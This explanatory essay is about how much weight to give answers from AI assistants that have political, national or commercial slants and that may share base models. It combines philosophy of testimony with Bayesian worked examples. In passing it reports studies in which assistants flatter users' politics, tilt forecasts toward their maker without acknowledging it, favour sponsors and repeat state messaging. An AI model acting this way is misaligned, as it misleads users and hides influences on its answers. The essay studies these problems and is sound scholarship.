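# How to weigh answers from AI systems with known institutional slants

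## What it means to take an AI system's word

Many people rely on answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok much as they rely on a newspaper or a well-read friend. Philosophers call it testimony when a person believes a claim on a source's word. The term also works for AI answers, as long as it doesn't imply that the system means or intends anything. AI testimony is hard to weigh because companies shape how their systems answer contested questions, and because products with different names often use the same underlying model.

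Suppose a student in Athens asks three AI assistants, each owned by a different company, whether Greece or Turkey has the better claim to a group of disputed islets in the Aegean. She asks in Greek, and all three answer that the Greek claim is stronger, for much the same reasons. If she has heard that one of them leans to one side on such questions, she has to decide how much to discount its answer and how much the other two answers add. They could add a great deal if the three systems arrived at the same view separately, but almost nothing if all three run the same model. Both decisions depend on how companies make these products.

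### How a company assembles an assistant

The core of an assistant is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, sets out the stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word across huge amounts of text, and its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) store what it learns. At this stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a question about Germany.

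Further training turns the model into an assistant. Engineers show it prompts paired with good responses, and about 1,000 pairs can be enough. The model then writes four to nine answers to a prompt, raters rank them, and the engineers adjust the model until it produces the kind of answer that ranks high. The result can serve as a base model on which its maker, and often other companies, build products.

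More layers lie between the base model and the user. The operator, the company that runs the product, writes a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives with every conversation and users normally do not see. Filters can block a question or alter an answer. Many products also search the web and pass the pages to the model, and some keep a memory of what the user said in earlier conversations.

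Slant, a tendency to favour one side of a question more often than the evidence warrants, can enter at any of these points. Pre-training text is the most obvious likely source. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that asking a question in a given language pulls the answer towards the documents in that language. It gives the example of the Aegean dispute, where Greek documents may more often support the Greek position and Turkish documents the Turkish one. A model could therefore have this slant even if the company that built it had never considered the dispute.

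The further training gives a maker more direct influence. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small models whose makers had released versions from before and after this stage. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and made each model choose which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less so. A model with a real preference should name a different country the second time. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before further training, but afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the shift matched the maker's home, towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. The sample is small, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, although a test that also counts the sizes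 of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The early versions may also have had preferences that the multiple-choice test didn't detect.

An operator can slant a model's answers without retraining it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were Kingo, a fictional assistant, and the models came to favour Ramp AI, the fictional company behind it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had 23 models recommend flights under a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, favouring sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. That was a simulation, and advertising in real chatbots so far looks milder. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial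 Intervention* (2026), the platforms' own documents describe labelled advertisements that are mostly separate from the answer.

A model's answers can even depend on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 diverged on China-related topics from a set of mostly Western models, while the copy on Amazon's cloud service did not.

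Search introduces a slant when an AI product draws on slanted sources. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reported the researcher Simon Willison's discovery that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, checked Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

What the system has learned about the user can also affect its answer. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked a question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT sided with every kind of user, while Grok accommodated only conservatives. If the student's assistant has stored the fact that she is Greek, that may affect its answer. She has little chance of finding out, because developers disclose only part of the process, as Timoneda notes, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

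### How separate products come to share an error

Two AI products may agree simply because they share a base model. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports Musk's announcement that a product under the Grok name would use a model from Anthropic, a competitor. Someone who checks Claude's answer against that product may be comparing two answers from Claude.

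The same thing happens less visibly with models that anyone can download. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that in the first half of 2025, 39 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, were built on the Qwen family. The licences do not require developers to name the base model. The researchers tested models from ten companies, some Chinese originals and some built on them, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. In other cases outsiders can only suspect a connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

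Models can also be related through distillation, in which engineers train one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. That is a competitor's account, but companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models.

It is unclear how much slant passes between models this way. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a test by CTGT, a company that sells distilled models. A DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the model CTGT had trained on DeepSeek's output answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. The test covered only one pair of models, and nobody has established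 why the censorship didn't carry over. The result need not conflict with what Colville and colleagues found, because a product built directly on Qwen starts from Qwen's weights, while CTGT's model learned only from DeepSeek's answers.

Two models with no common ancestor may still make the same errors, because their makers drew on much the same text and trained towards much the same goals. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that this could lead whole societies to gather and judge evidence in the same few ways. Timoneda describes how common training methods teach models to agree with the user, because raters tend to prefer such answers, and to guess confidently, because tests reward that over admitting uncertainty. If all three companies train this way, all three assistants may side with the student and fail to tell her that the question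 is open.

There is some evidence that models from different companies and countries share a slant. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. The language of the prompt explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' neutral point as the choice of model did. The average of the other ten models predicted each model's pattern across languages and topics fairly well (a mean correlation of 0.61). The student switched assistants twice but kept using the same language, so she varied the factor that probably mattered less.

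Web search could make the answers more or less independent. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Wikipedia was the most cited site both in Google's AI Overviews (28% of queries) and in the GPT search system it examined (49%), so one bad Wikipedia article could cause the same error in both. But the overlap may be smaller than this suggests. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) collected the pages that four AI search engines cited on one day in June, and 509 of the 528 addresses were cited by only one engine. The sample is small, though, and different addresses can carry the same news agency story. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a study of consumer topics, found that AI engines fall back on the same concentrated set of sources for niche subjects, which may well include an obscure group of islets.

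Reliance by many people on one system is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. The list comes either from the firm's own recruiter or from an algorithm available to both firms and more accurate than either recruiter.

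If both firms use the algorithm, whichever chooses second must take the second name on the shared list. A separate ranking would often have put someone else first. Under the model's assumptions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the top name on either is better on average than the runner-up. So separate rankings have a benefit beyond their accuracy, which the firms lose when they share one. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, there are some levels of accuracy at which each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than their recruiters would have found.

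A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, puts a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that the risk to overall welfare seems not to be grave. The student is also not competing with anyone for an answer. The narrower lesson for her is that the most accurate source available can still be worth very little as a second opinion on itself.

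### Random error and slant

Some of the error in any answer comes from chance. Assistants usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Ask Again* (2026) measured this for ranked lists. Pairs of ChatGPT runs that used the same search query and cited the same websites still averaged 0.819 on a similarity scale where identical lists score 1.

For a question with a numerical answer, one can write:

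answer = truth + slant + random error

Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance of some event, the assistants share a downward slant of 10 points, and random error typically moves an answer by 6 points. If the random errors are independent, the average of *n* answers has a typical random error of 6/√*n* points, which is about 3.5 for three answers and 0.6 for a hundred, but the slant remains 10 points. The average of a hundred answers is therefore very close to 30%, and its small random error makes this wrong figure look more reliable.

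Slants that differ between makers can partly cancel. If one system's answers run 10 points too low and another's run 10 points too high, their average will be about right, while asking either one again only removes chance variation. Switching to a rival helps only to the extent that the rival lacks the slant or leans the other way. Amayuelas and colleagues found that all 11 models treated the two sides unevenly, and in the same direction, on gender, immigration and climate change, so switching among those models would not remove the slant.

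### What makes a slant known

An institutional slant comes from the organisation behind a system and may be political, national or commercial. Grok showed a political slant when it posted about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI, the company behind Grok, admitted that an unauthorised change to the system prompt on 14 May 2025 had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by IT-Online).

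*CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US government agency NIST, tested a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on the test questions.

A commercial slant can be harder to spot. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower odds when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was another firm. The difference showed up only when the researchers changed the company's name and compared many answers. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely acknowledged that its estimate had moved.

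A slant counts as known when the user has evidence about its direction and the subjects it affects. Knowing that a company has a motive to slant its model is not enough. In the same test, GPT was neutral about OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against its maker, Google. One of the four Chinese companies that Bladon and Bent studied had moved its model away from China. The subjects matter as much as the direction. DeepSeek-R1 differed from the other models on China but was close to them on US politics.

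Evidence of which way a model leans doesn't establish how far it leans, partly because the size of the slant changes with the circumstances. The 26% for Moonshot's model in Chinese fell to 7% in English. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Results also depend on the testing method. He cites work in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

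Reading the hidden instructions, which xAI promised to publish after the May incident, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, would not be enough either. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, the same mild request to favour sponsors led Claude 4.5 Opus to recommend the more expensive flight 28% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 83% of the time. A customer who had seen the request would have known which airlines it favoured, but not how often the system would recommend the more expensive flight.

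## Philosophical arguments about slanted and dependent sources

When a friend says the museum closes at five, most people believe it without checking because they assume the friend knows and is sincere. People rely on a thermometer because thermometers have a good record, and sincerity is irrelevant. An AI answer reads like the friend's remark, but there is probably no sincerity behind it, and philosophers disagree about how to treat it.

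### Whether an AI system can testify

Philosophers usually hold that only persons can testify. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) traces this view to three assumptions: a testifier intends to tell someone something, is responsible for the truth of the claim, and can be an object of trust. Trust here means more than reliance, because a person who trusts can be betrayed. Freiman agrees that AI systems meet none of these requirements, but points out that people do form beliefs from their output, and that he changed his own views on affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT.

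Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". An output qualifies if it states a claim (or lets the hearer infer one), an AI generated it without direct human involvement, and the hearer experiences it much as she would a person's statement. A recorded announcement at a railway station doesn't qualify, since no AI composed the words. The people and institutions behind the system are responsible for the claim, although Freiman leaves open how to divide responsibility among so many contributors. The student with the Aegean question can therefore sensibly ask who trained her assistant and what they had to gain, but not whether it is being honest with her.

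Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that a new category of "AI-testimony" helps anyone choose between two systems that disagree. The category may also exclude cases that matter. If a college student has several models write an essay and hands in the one she likes best, her professor may learn something from it, but it might not count as AI-testimony because a human selected the text. Bell suggests that philosophers should treat an AI system like a human testifier unless it obviously differs from one in a way relevant to the question. When two human experts disagree, a layperson can consider what other experts think, each one's past record, and their interests and biases. These checks help show who is likely to be right, and Bell argues that they do so whether or not the expert has intentions or can be sincere, so they should work for AI systems too.

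Bell lists training data and post-training among the features that AI systems have and people lack, but he judges that they make no difference to the choice between two experts. That is convincing when a user compares track records, but less so when the user counts how many systems agree. These features surely can matter then, because two AI products can run on exactly the same weights, whereas even human experts who had the same teacher have different brains.

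Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, is more pessimistic. He describes five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them to some degree. One is to defer to an established authority, but in his view a chatbot can't be one, because it models only how people talk and not the world they talk about. Another is to look for the style of someone who knows the field. Fluency and knowledge tend to go together in people, but a language model learns the style whether or not the content is right. A third is to ask whether a claim is plausible. This still rules out absurd answers, but a plausible answer may be only a guess, and its wording doesn't reliably show whether it is.

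A more careful reader tests the source on questions she can already answer, and trusts it on the rest if it does well. This works for most sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. Magnus tried ChatGPT 3.5 on the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a label found in only a handful of papers. The model could explain a closely related and much-discussed argument quite well and still get the thesis badly wrong. In one exchange, it listed Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as two of the three people the thesis is named after.

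The remaining method is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one of them reports. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is "little better" than asking one. His only support is the example of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real and was told that they were. This example shows the danger of asking the same system twice, but it isn't much evidence about asking a different one.

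Some of this is out of date. The examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT could not look up the lawyer's cases. Many current products search the web and link to the pages they use, so a user can check them. The point about testing a source still holds, but the test has to cover the subject where the user suspects a slant. A user who tested DeepSeek-R1 only on US politics, where it was close to Western models, would not have learned how it answers questions on China.

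Many users will not run any test. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, argue that chatbots invite too much trust because they converse like a person while their data and workings stay hidden. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, proposes that, whatever one thinks about human experts, people should add AI advice to their own reasons rather than replace those reasons with it. He wants people to stay in control, but the rule also helps with slant, since a user who has dropped her other reasons has nothing to compare the answer with.

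### What counts as bias

Worsnip's *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, which is about newspapers and broadcasters, distinguishes three meanings of "biased". One is that a source isn't even-handed. An even-handed source reports the competing views without choosing between them, and Worsnip considers this a bad standard. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the human causes of climate change, balance makes it look unclear. Balance also lets a liar suppress a truth by denying it. And no source has room for every view, so someone has to decide which are reasonable enough to include. An AI assistant that gave each side of every contested question equal space would meet this standard and could still mislead.

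"Biased" could also mean inaccurate, but then every source will look biased to the people who disagree with it, because anyone who believes a claim has to think that a source denying it is inaccurate. Calling a source biased would then add nothing to calling it wrong, and would give the other side no reason to change what they read.

Worsnip prefers to define a biased source as one whose reporting has come under an illicit influence. With beliefs, the typical case is motivated reasoning, in which a person's wish for a conclusion affects how she handles the evidence. For example, an opponent of government regulation might doubt that people cause climate change because, if they do, the remedy probably includes regulation. Bias is harder to distinguish in the choice of stories. Every editor has to judge what is important, and that judgement will reflect the editor's values, so Worsnip doesn't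 count it as bias. But an editor who drops a story because it is inconvenient for the newspaper's position is biased, and a reader can object to that even if she shares the position.

Readers can see what a paper printed but rarely why, though money sometimes gives a clue. Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. The study found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a reason to be cautious about company-sponsored reports in general, though it doesn't show which of them are wrong.

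AI systems are in one respect easier to examine than newspapers, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times and change a single word, which nobody can do with a newspaper. Betley and colleagues did this with the company's name in their investment prompts. The name has no bearing on whether the AI bubble will burst, so when Claude's odds changed with it, they had found an illicit influence without having to know the true odds or anyone's motives. Such an influence has to be something like a training choice or an instruction, since a model probably has no motives in the ordinary sense. Ordinary users can't easily run this test on an assistant, but they can look up the results.

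Slant is measured against what the evidence warrants, so it is close to inaccuracy, and people will tend to see it in answers they dislike. Evidence about influence, such as these results, partly protects against this, because people who disagree about the islets can still agree that an investment's name shouldn't change a forecast.

### Choosing between slanted sources

Worsnip argues that the advice to use only unbiased sources fails on either of two meanings of "unbiased". If it means accurate, people who follow the advice will each end up with sources that agree with them. If it means free of illicit influence, they mostly can't tell which sources qualify, and there is good evidence of motivated reasoning on all sides of politics. A few sources may resist motivated reasoning well enough, but there is no reason to expect them all to belong to one side, so someone who used them would still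 be reading across the political spectrum.

Regina Rini takes nearly the opposite position. As Worsnip reports her 2017 argument, people of any party can reasonably put more trust in sources that share their politics. Someone who learns that a speaker belongs to her party learns that the speaker tends to reach what she sees as the right answers to questions of value. In her view, this makes the speaker a better judge of such questions than an opponent. Rini extends this to factual reporting, because deciding which facts are worth reporting takes a value judgement.

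Worsnip objects, first, that a source doesn't become trustworthy just because someone's existing views make it look trustworthy. If it did, a racist who thinks that black people constantly lie would be reasonable in disbelieving them. Second, people who share a reader's values may be good at picking out which claims would matter if true, but that is no reason to think they are good at telling which claims are true. This second objection seems to merit more weight, because it holds even for someone who accepts Rini's view of values.

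Rini's argument has a further weakness when applied to AI assistants, which may adapt to whoever is asking. A newspaper prints the same editorial for all its readers, so a reader who agrees with it has at least learned something about the paper. Timoneda found that GPT sided with every kind of user on abortion. If an assistant appears to share every user's values, that apparent agreement is not evidence of good judgement.

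Worsnip concludes that people ought to consult sources with differing outlooks. He expects every outlet to play down inconvenient news, though some more than others. A reader can't simply discount for this, because she doesn't know what is missing until she compares outlets. He suggests subscribing to the daily emails of the *Guardian* and the *Times* for two weeks, and predicts that a reader will find no outright falsehoods but will notice that each paper plays down news that doesn't suit it. Consulting varied sources needn't take extra time, since the same amount of reading is worth more when it is spread over different outlets. It also doesn't oblige anyone to read a source that she has good reason to think factually unreliable.

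### What a filter does to agreement

A case that Worsnip adapts from the philosopher Roger White shows why it matters how sources came to agree. A guest at a party full of economics professors asks several of them whether interest rates will go up this year, and they all say yes. Normally their agreement would be fairly good evidence that rates will go up. Then the guest learns that someone at the door had asked every professor the same question and shot everyone who didn't say yes.

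The professors in the room are as expert as before, and each may have excellent reasons. But the guest would have heard only "yes" whatever the other economists thought, so the professors' agreement is much weaker evidence, and perhaps no evidence at all. If she has no way of finding out about the door, she isn't unreasonable to believe them, although her evidence is worse than she thinks.

If a company trains a model until it stops giving a certain answer, or blocks that answer with a filter, the user will see only the answers that remain, and asking again will produce more of the same. Once she has evidence of this selection, she should discount the agreement among the answers, even if she has no idea whether the view they share is true.

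White's guest could also count how many professors are missing. If 48 of the 50 who arrived are still in the room, their agreement is good evidence after all, but if only three are left, most of the profession evidently didn't expect a rise. Refusals are the nearest equivalent among AI systems, so a user who compares several assistants should note which of them decline to answer. But a refusal can have many causes, and a model that has learned to give the approved answer won't refuse, so counting refusals won't reveal its slant.

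Worsnip's case for varied sources applies only partly to models that share an origin. Rival newspapers send out different reporters, and each has a motive to print what the other leaves out. Suppose two companies use the same base model, one with a left-wing system prompt and the other with a right-wing one. The answers will differ in tone and emphasis, and comparing them may well reveal what each operator would rather not mention. But if the base model never learned about some document, or learned in training to avoid it, neither product is likely to mention it unless a web search finds it. A user who consults both may then think she has heard both sides, even though both leave out the same information.

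So using assistants with different outlooks protects against a slant only if the slant entered at a stage where the products differ. If the student in Athens switches to an assistant from a Turkish company but still asks in Greek, Greek documents may still influence the answers she gets. But unlike a newspaper reader, she can ask the same source for the strongest case on the other side, or ask her question in Turkish.

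### When a second believer adds nothing

Goldman argues that when two experts disagree, counting how many others support each one isn't enough to decide between them. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Because they hold the same beliefs, the followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Similarly, if three people have passed on a rumour, a fourth who merely repeats what they said gives the hearer no new reason to believe it.

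Goldman makes this precise with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that two sources, X and Y, both assert a claim H. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the rules of probability split the ratio for the pair into two factors:

ratio for both = [P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and not H)]

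The left-hand factor measures how strongly X's word alone supports H, and the right-hand factor measures how much Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether H is true. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

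Y can meet this condition by reaching the belief separately, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs her own experiment. Y can also start from X's view, examine the reasons for it, and be ready to reject it. Y needs only some ability to disagree with X where X is mistaken, not complete independence. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or depend less on one another. Goldman's example is that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, they wouldn't deserve more belief.

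Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle isn't true in general, that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples aren't convincing. The cancellation is only arithmetic, so a successful objection would presumably have to show that real followers seldom meet the condition, or that listeners can seldom know that they do.

Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection is about what real followers do. Barnett explains it in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are about equally good at logic. Anna rejects a statement, Beth accepts it, and Chad copies Beth. It seems that an onlooker shouldn't count Chad's answer. Lackey says this depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer, or only satisfied himself that she was reliable, his copying gives an onlooker some further reason to believe her. If he copied blindly, he formed his belief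 irrationally and so isn't the equal of the other two. Lackey thinks this is enough to explain why his answer doesn't count, without a general principle about dependence.

Barnett defends the principle. He argues that Chad's answer adds nothing if an onlooker who knew Beth's answer could have been certain in advance that Chad would give the same one. Chad's agreement therefore adds something if he checks what he copies and catches half of Beth's mistakes, but not if he checks and never changes an answer. In the case where Chad only looked into Beth's reliability, Barnett counts his good opinion of Beth as evidence in her favour, but not his writing down her answer, because the good opinion would count just as much if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

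In another of Barnett's cases, nobody copies anyone. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. Dawn uses head movements, which also work 90% of the time. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should be undecided, because the millions have in effect made one judgement many times over. Lackey's explanation of the blind copier doesn't apply here, because the millions may never have met and aren't irrational.

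In practice, the two sides are closer than they look. Lackey and Barnett both give weight to a follower who might have refused to follow, but none to one who would have gone along with anything.

### What kind of follower a derived model is

Two products that run on the same base model under different names can look independent because random error sometimes makes them disagree. In Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Chad's answer also adds no evidence under Goldman's condition, because a six is no more likely when Beth is wrong than when she is right.

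A user of AI products is in a slightly different position because she sees only imperfect copies of Beth's paper. If Beth is right five times in six and several Chads each roll their own die, then on a yes-or-no question with no other evidence, one Chad is right 72% of the time, and two who agree are right 81% of the time. Agreement among more Chads never raises the figure above 83%, the chance that Beth herself is right. Asking again helps a little, until the user has a good idea of how the base model tends to answer. For products of this kind, Magnus's "little better" seems about right.

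Further training can make a derived model a useful check on its base model, but only if it makes the two more likely to disagree where the base model is wrong. If a company trains a base model on medical answers that doctors have corrected, the new model should differ from the old one mainly where the old one was wrong, so its agreement elsewhere is some evidence that the shared answer is right. A company that retrains a model to sound more cheerful, or to favour the company's home country, may produce plenty of disagreement without making it any more likely where the base model is mistaken.

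CTGT trained a model on DeepSeek's output, and it didn't repeat DeepSeek's denial about the Uyghur camps. This shows that a model can differ on an important question from the one it was trained on. If the two agreed on a related question, that would be somewhat stronger evidence than agreement between two copies, though a single test is weak evidence. Barnett stresses that dependence applies to particular opinions, not to sources as a whole. Two related products might deserve to count as one source on Chinese history and as nearly two on cancer drugs.

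A company that builds on someone else's model has presumably tried the alternatives, much as Chad looked into Beth's reliability, so its choice of base model is also some evidence for that model. By Barnett's reasoning, the user should count that choice in the model's favour, but shouldn't then count the product's answers as well. The choice is poor evidence on a contested question, though, because companies probably choose a base model for its price, licence or coding ability, and not for its answers about the Aegean.

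Models with no common ancestor but similar training can agree on a wrong answer without copying one another, just as people can when they all judge chickens by their strut.

Dependence can also work in the user's favour. Barnett calculates that if two independent sources are each right five times in six, they are right about 96% of the time when they agree. The figure is higher if they have complementary strengths and so seldom make the same mistake. Systems with opposed slants may come close to this. An assistant that leans towards Greece and one that leans towards Turkey will seldom be wrong in the same direction, so an answer that both give deserves more confidence than usual. Worsnip doesn't give this reason for consulting sources with different outlooks; his argument is about what each source leaves out.

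Users often have to make an assumption about how two AI products are related. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may treat experts' opinions as independent and simply count them. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often share influences even when neither has influenced the other. His caution applies even more to AI products, which may share a base model without their makers disclosing it. A user who doesn't know the origins of two assistants should probably give the second one's agreement some weight, but much less than an independent opinion.

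## How much an answer should change a belief, in numbers

A second assistant of unknown origin deserves less weight than an independent one. Probability theory can show how much less, given how often each source is wrong and how often they are wrong together. In each example here, the user thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone answers.

### One slanted source

Bayes's rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% equals odds of 4 to 1.

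odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Goldman used the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a source's word supports a claim. List (2004) points out in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that this ratio doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand. Two people who start from different odds can therefore agree on how strongly an answer supports the claim.

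Suppose the student in Athens asks whether an old survey map marks one of the islets as Greek, which is a question with a definite answer. Her assistant leans towards Greece. It answers "yes" 95% of the time if the map does mark the islet as Greek, and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is therefore 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A "yes" raises her belief from 50% to only 61%, because she would probably have got that answer either way.

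A "no" should move her much further. The assistant answers "no" 5% of the time when the truth is yes and 40% of the time when the truth is no, so the ratio is 0.05/0.40, or 1/8. Her belief in "yes" falls 39 points to 11%, compared with a rise of 11 points after a "yes", although she will get a "no" less than a quarter of the time.

An overall accuracy score would hide this difference. The assistant is right 95% of the time when the truth is yes and 40% of the time when it is no, which averages to 67.5%. A user who knew only the average would put the probability of yes at 67.5% after a "yes", which is somewhat too high, and at 32.5% after a "no", which is nearly three times what it should be. She needs a slanted source's error rate in each direction to weigh its answers properly.

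She also needs to get the direction of the slant right. If the assistant actually leans just as strongly towards Turkey, a "yes" has a ratio of 8 and should bring her belief to 89%.

### A second slanted source

Now suppose she asks a second assistant. She can multiply the two likelihood ratios if the assistants err independently, meaning that, whatever the truth is, an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely.

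If both assistants lean towards Greece to the same degree, two yeses have a combined ratio of about 2.5, and her belief rises to 71%. If the second assistant leans equally far towards Turkey, its "yes" has a ratio of 8, the combined ratio is about 12.7, and her belief rises to 93%. Most of the increase comes from the Turkish-leaning assistant, whose "yes" alone would have taken her to 89%.

The drawback of opposed slants is that, with these figures, the two assistants agree only 41% of the time. Whenever they disagree, their ratios cancel exactly and she is back at 50%.

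If two Greek-leaning assistants disagree, her belief in "yes" should fall to 17%, because their "no" is much stronger evidence than their "yes". If she asks three and gets two yeses and one "no", her belief should still be only 24%. It takes five yeses to outweigh one "no".

Counting votes works better when sources are equally accurate in both directions. List considers jurors who vote independently and are each right with the same probability *p*, whichever verdict is correct. If the majority outnumbers the minority by *m* votes, the likelihood ratio is

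(*p* / (1 − *p*))^*m*

so only the margin matters. A vote of 507 to 493 is therefore slightly better evidence than a unanimous vote of 12, since its margin is 14. Most people would probably guess the opposite.

List also shows that this result fails when jurors are better at recognising guilt than innocence. For a given margin in favour of "guilty", guilt then becomes less probable as the jury grows, and its probability approaches zero. The extra votes in a larger jury are split evenly between the two verdicts, and for jurors with this slant an "innocent" vote is stronger evidence than a "guilty" vote.

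### What it is worth to know the models' lineage

The examples so far assume that sources err independently. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) shows why a user can't check this from the answers alone. Two sources, each right 70% of the time, both answer "yes". The user should be 70% confident in that answer if one source copied the other, but 84.5% confident if the sources are independent. She sees the same answers either way, so any single figure she settles on will be wrong by at least 7 points in at least one of the two cases.

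The following example shows what information about lineage can add. Three models are each right 80% of the time. With probability *c*, all three repeat one shared draw, so they are right together or wrong together. Otherwise they answer independently. If they all give the right answer, it is either because the shared draw was right or because three separate answers were:

P(all three right) = 0.8*c* + 0.8³(1 − *c*)

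P(all three wrong) = 0.2*c* + 0.2³(1 − *c*)

On a yes-or-no question, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous "yes" is P(all three right) divided by P(all three wrong).

| *c* | All three right | All three wrong | Belief after all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 54.1% | 2.7% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 68.5% | 12.3% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 77.1% | 18.1% | 81% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

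A single model's answer would have raised the user's belief to 80%. At *c* = 0.6, two more models that agree add only five points.

Suppose the user thinks that *c* is either 0.1 or 0.9 and has no idea which. After all three products agree, she should be 86% confident. If she then learns that they come from separate base models and that *c* is 0.1, she can raise her confidence to 95%. If she learns that they are the same model under three names and that *c* is 0.9, she should lower it to 81%. Someone who wants to be 90% sure before she acts would act in the first case and keep looking in the second.

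She may be able to learn something about *c* from how often the three models split. They split on 43% of questions if *c* is 0.1, but on only about 5% if it is 0.9, so a few dozen questions would probably be enough to tell these two values apart. When the models split two to one, they can't have repeated a shared draw, so the majority answer has an 80% chance of being right whatever *c* is. If *c* is 0.9, a unanimous answer is hardly more likely to be right.

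A real disclosure that two products share a base model would show that they are related, but it wouldn't give the value of *c*. Bara adds that sources with no recorded link can still have an unrecorded common cause, and that a source that gains by looking independent has a motive to misstate where its reports came from.

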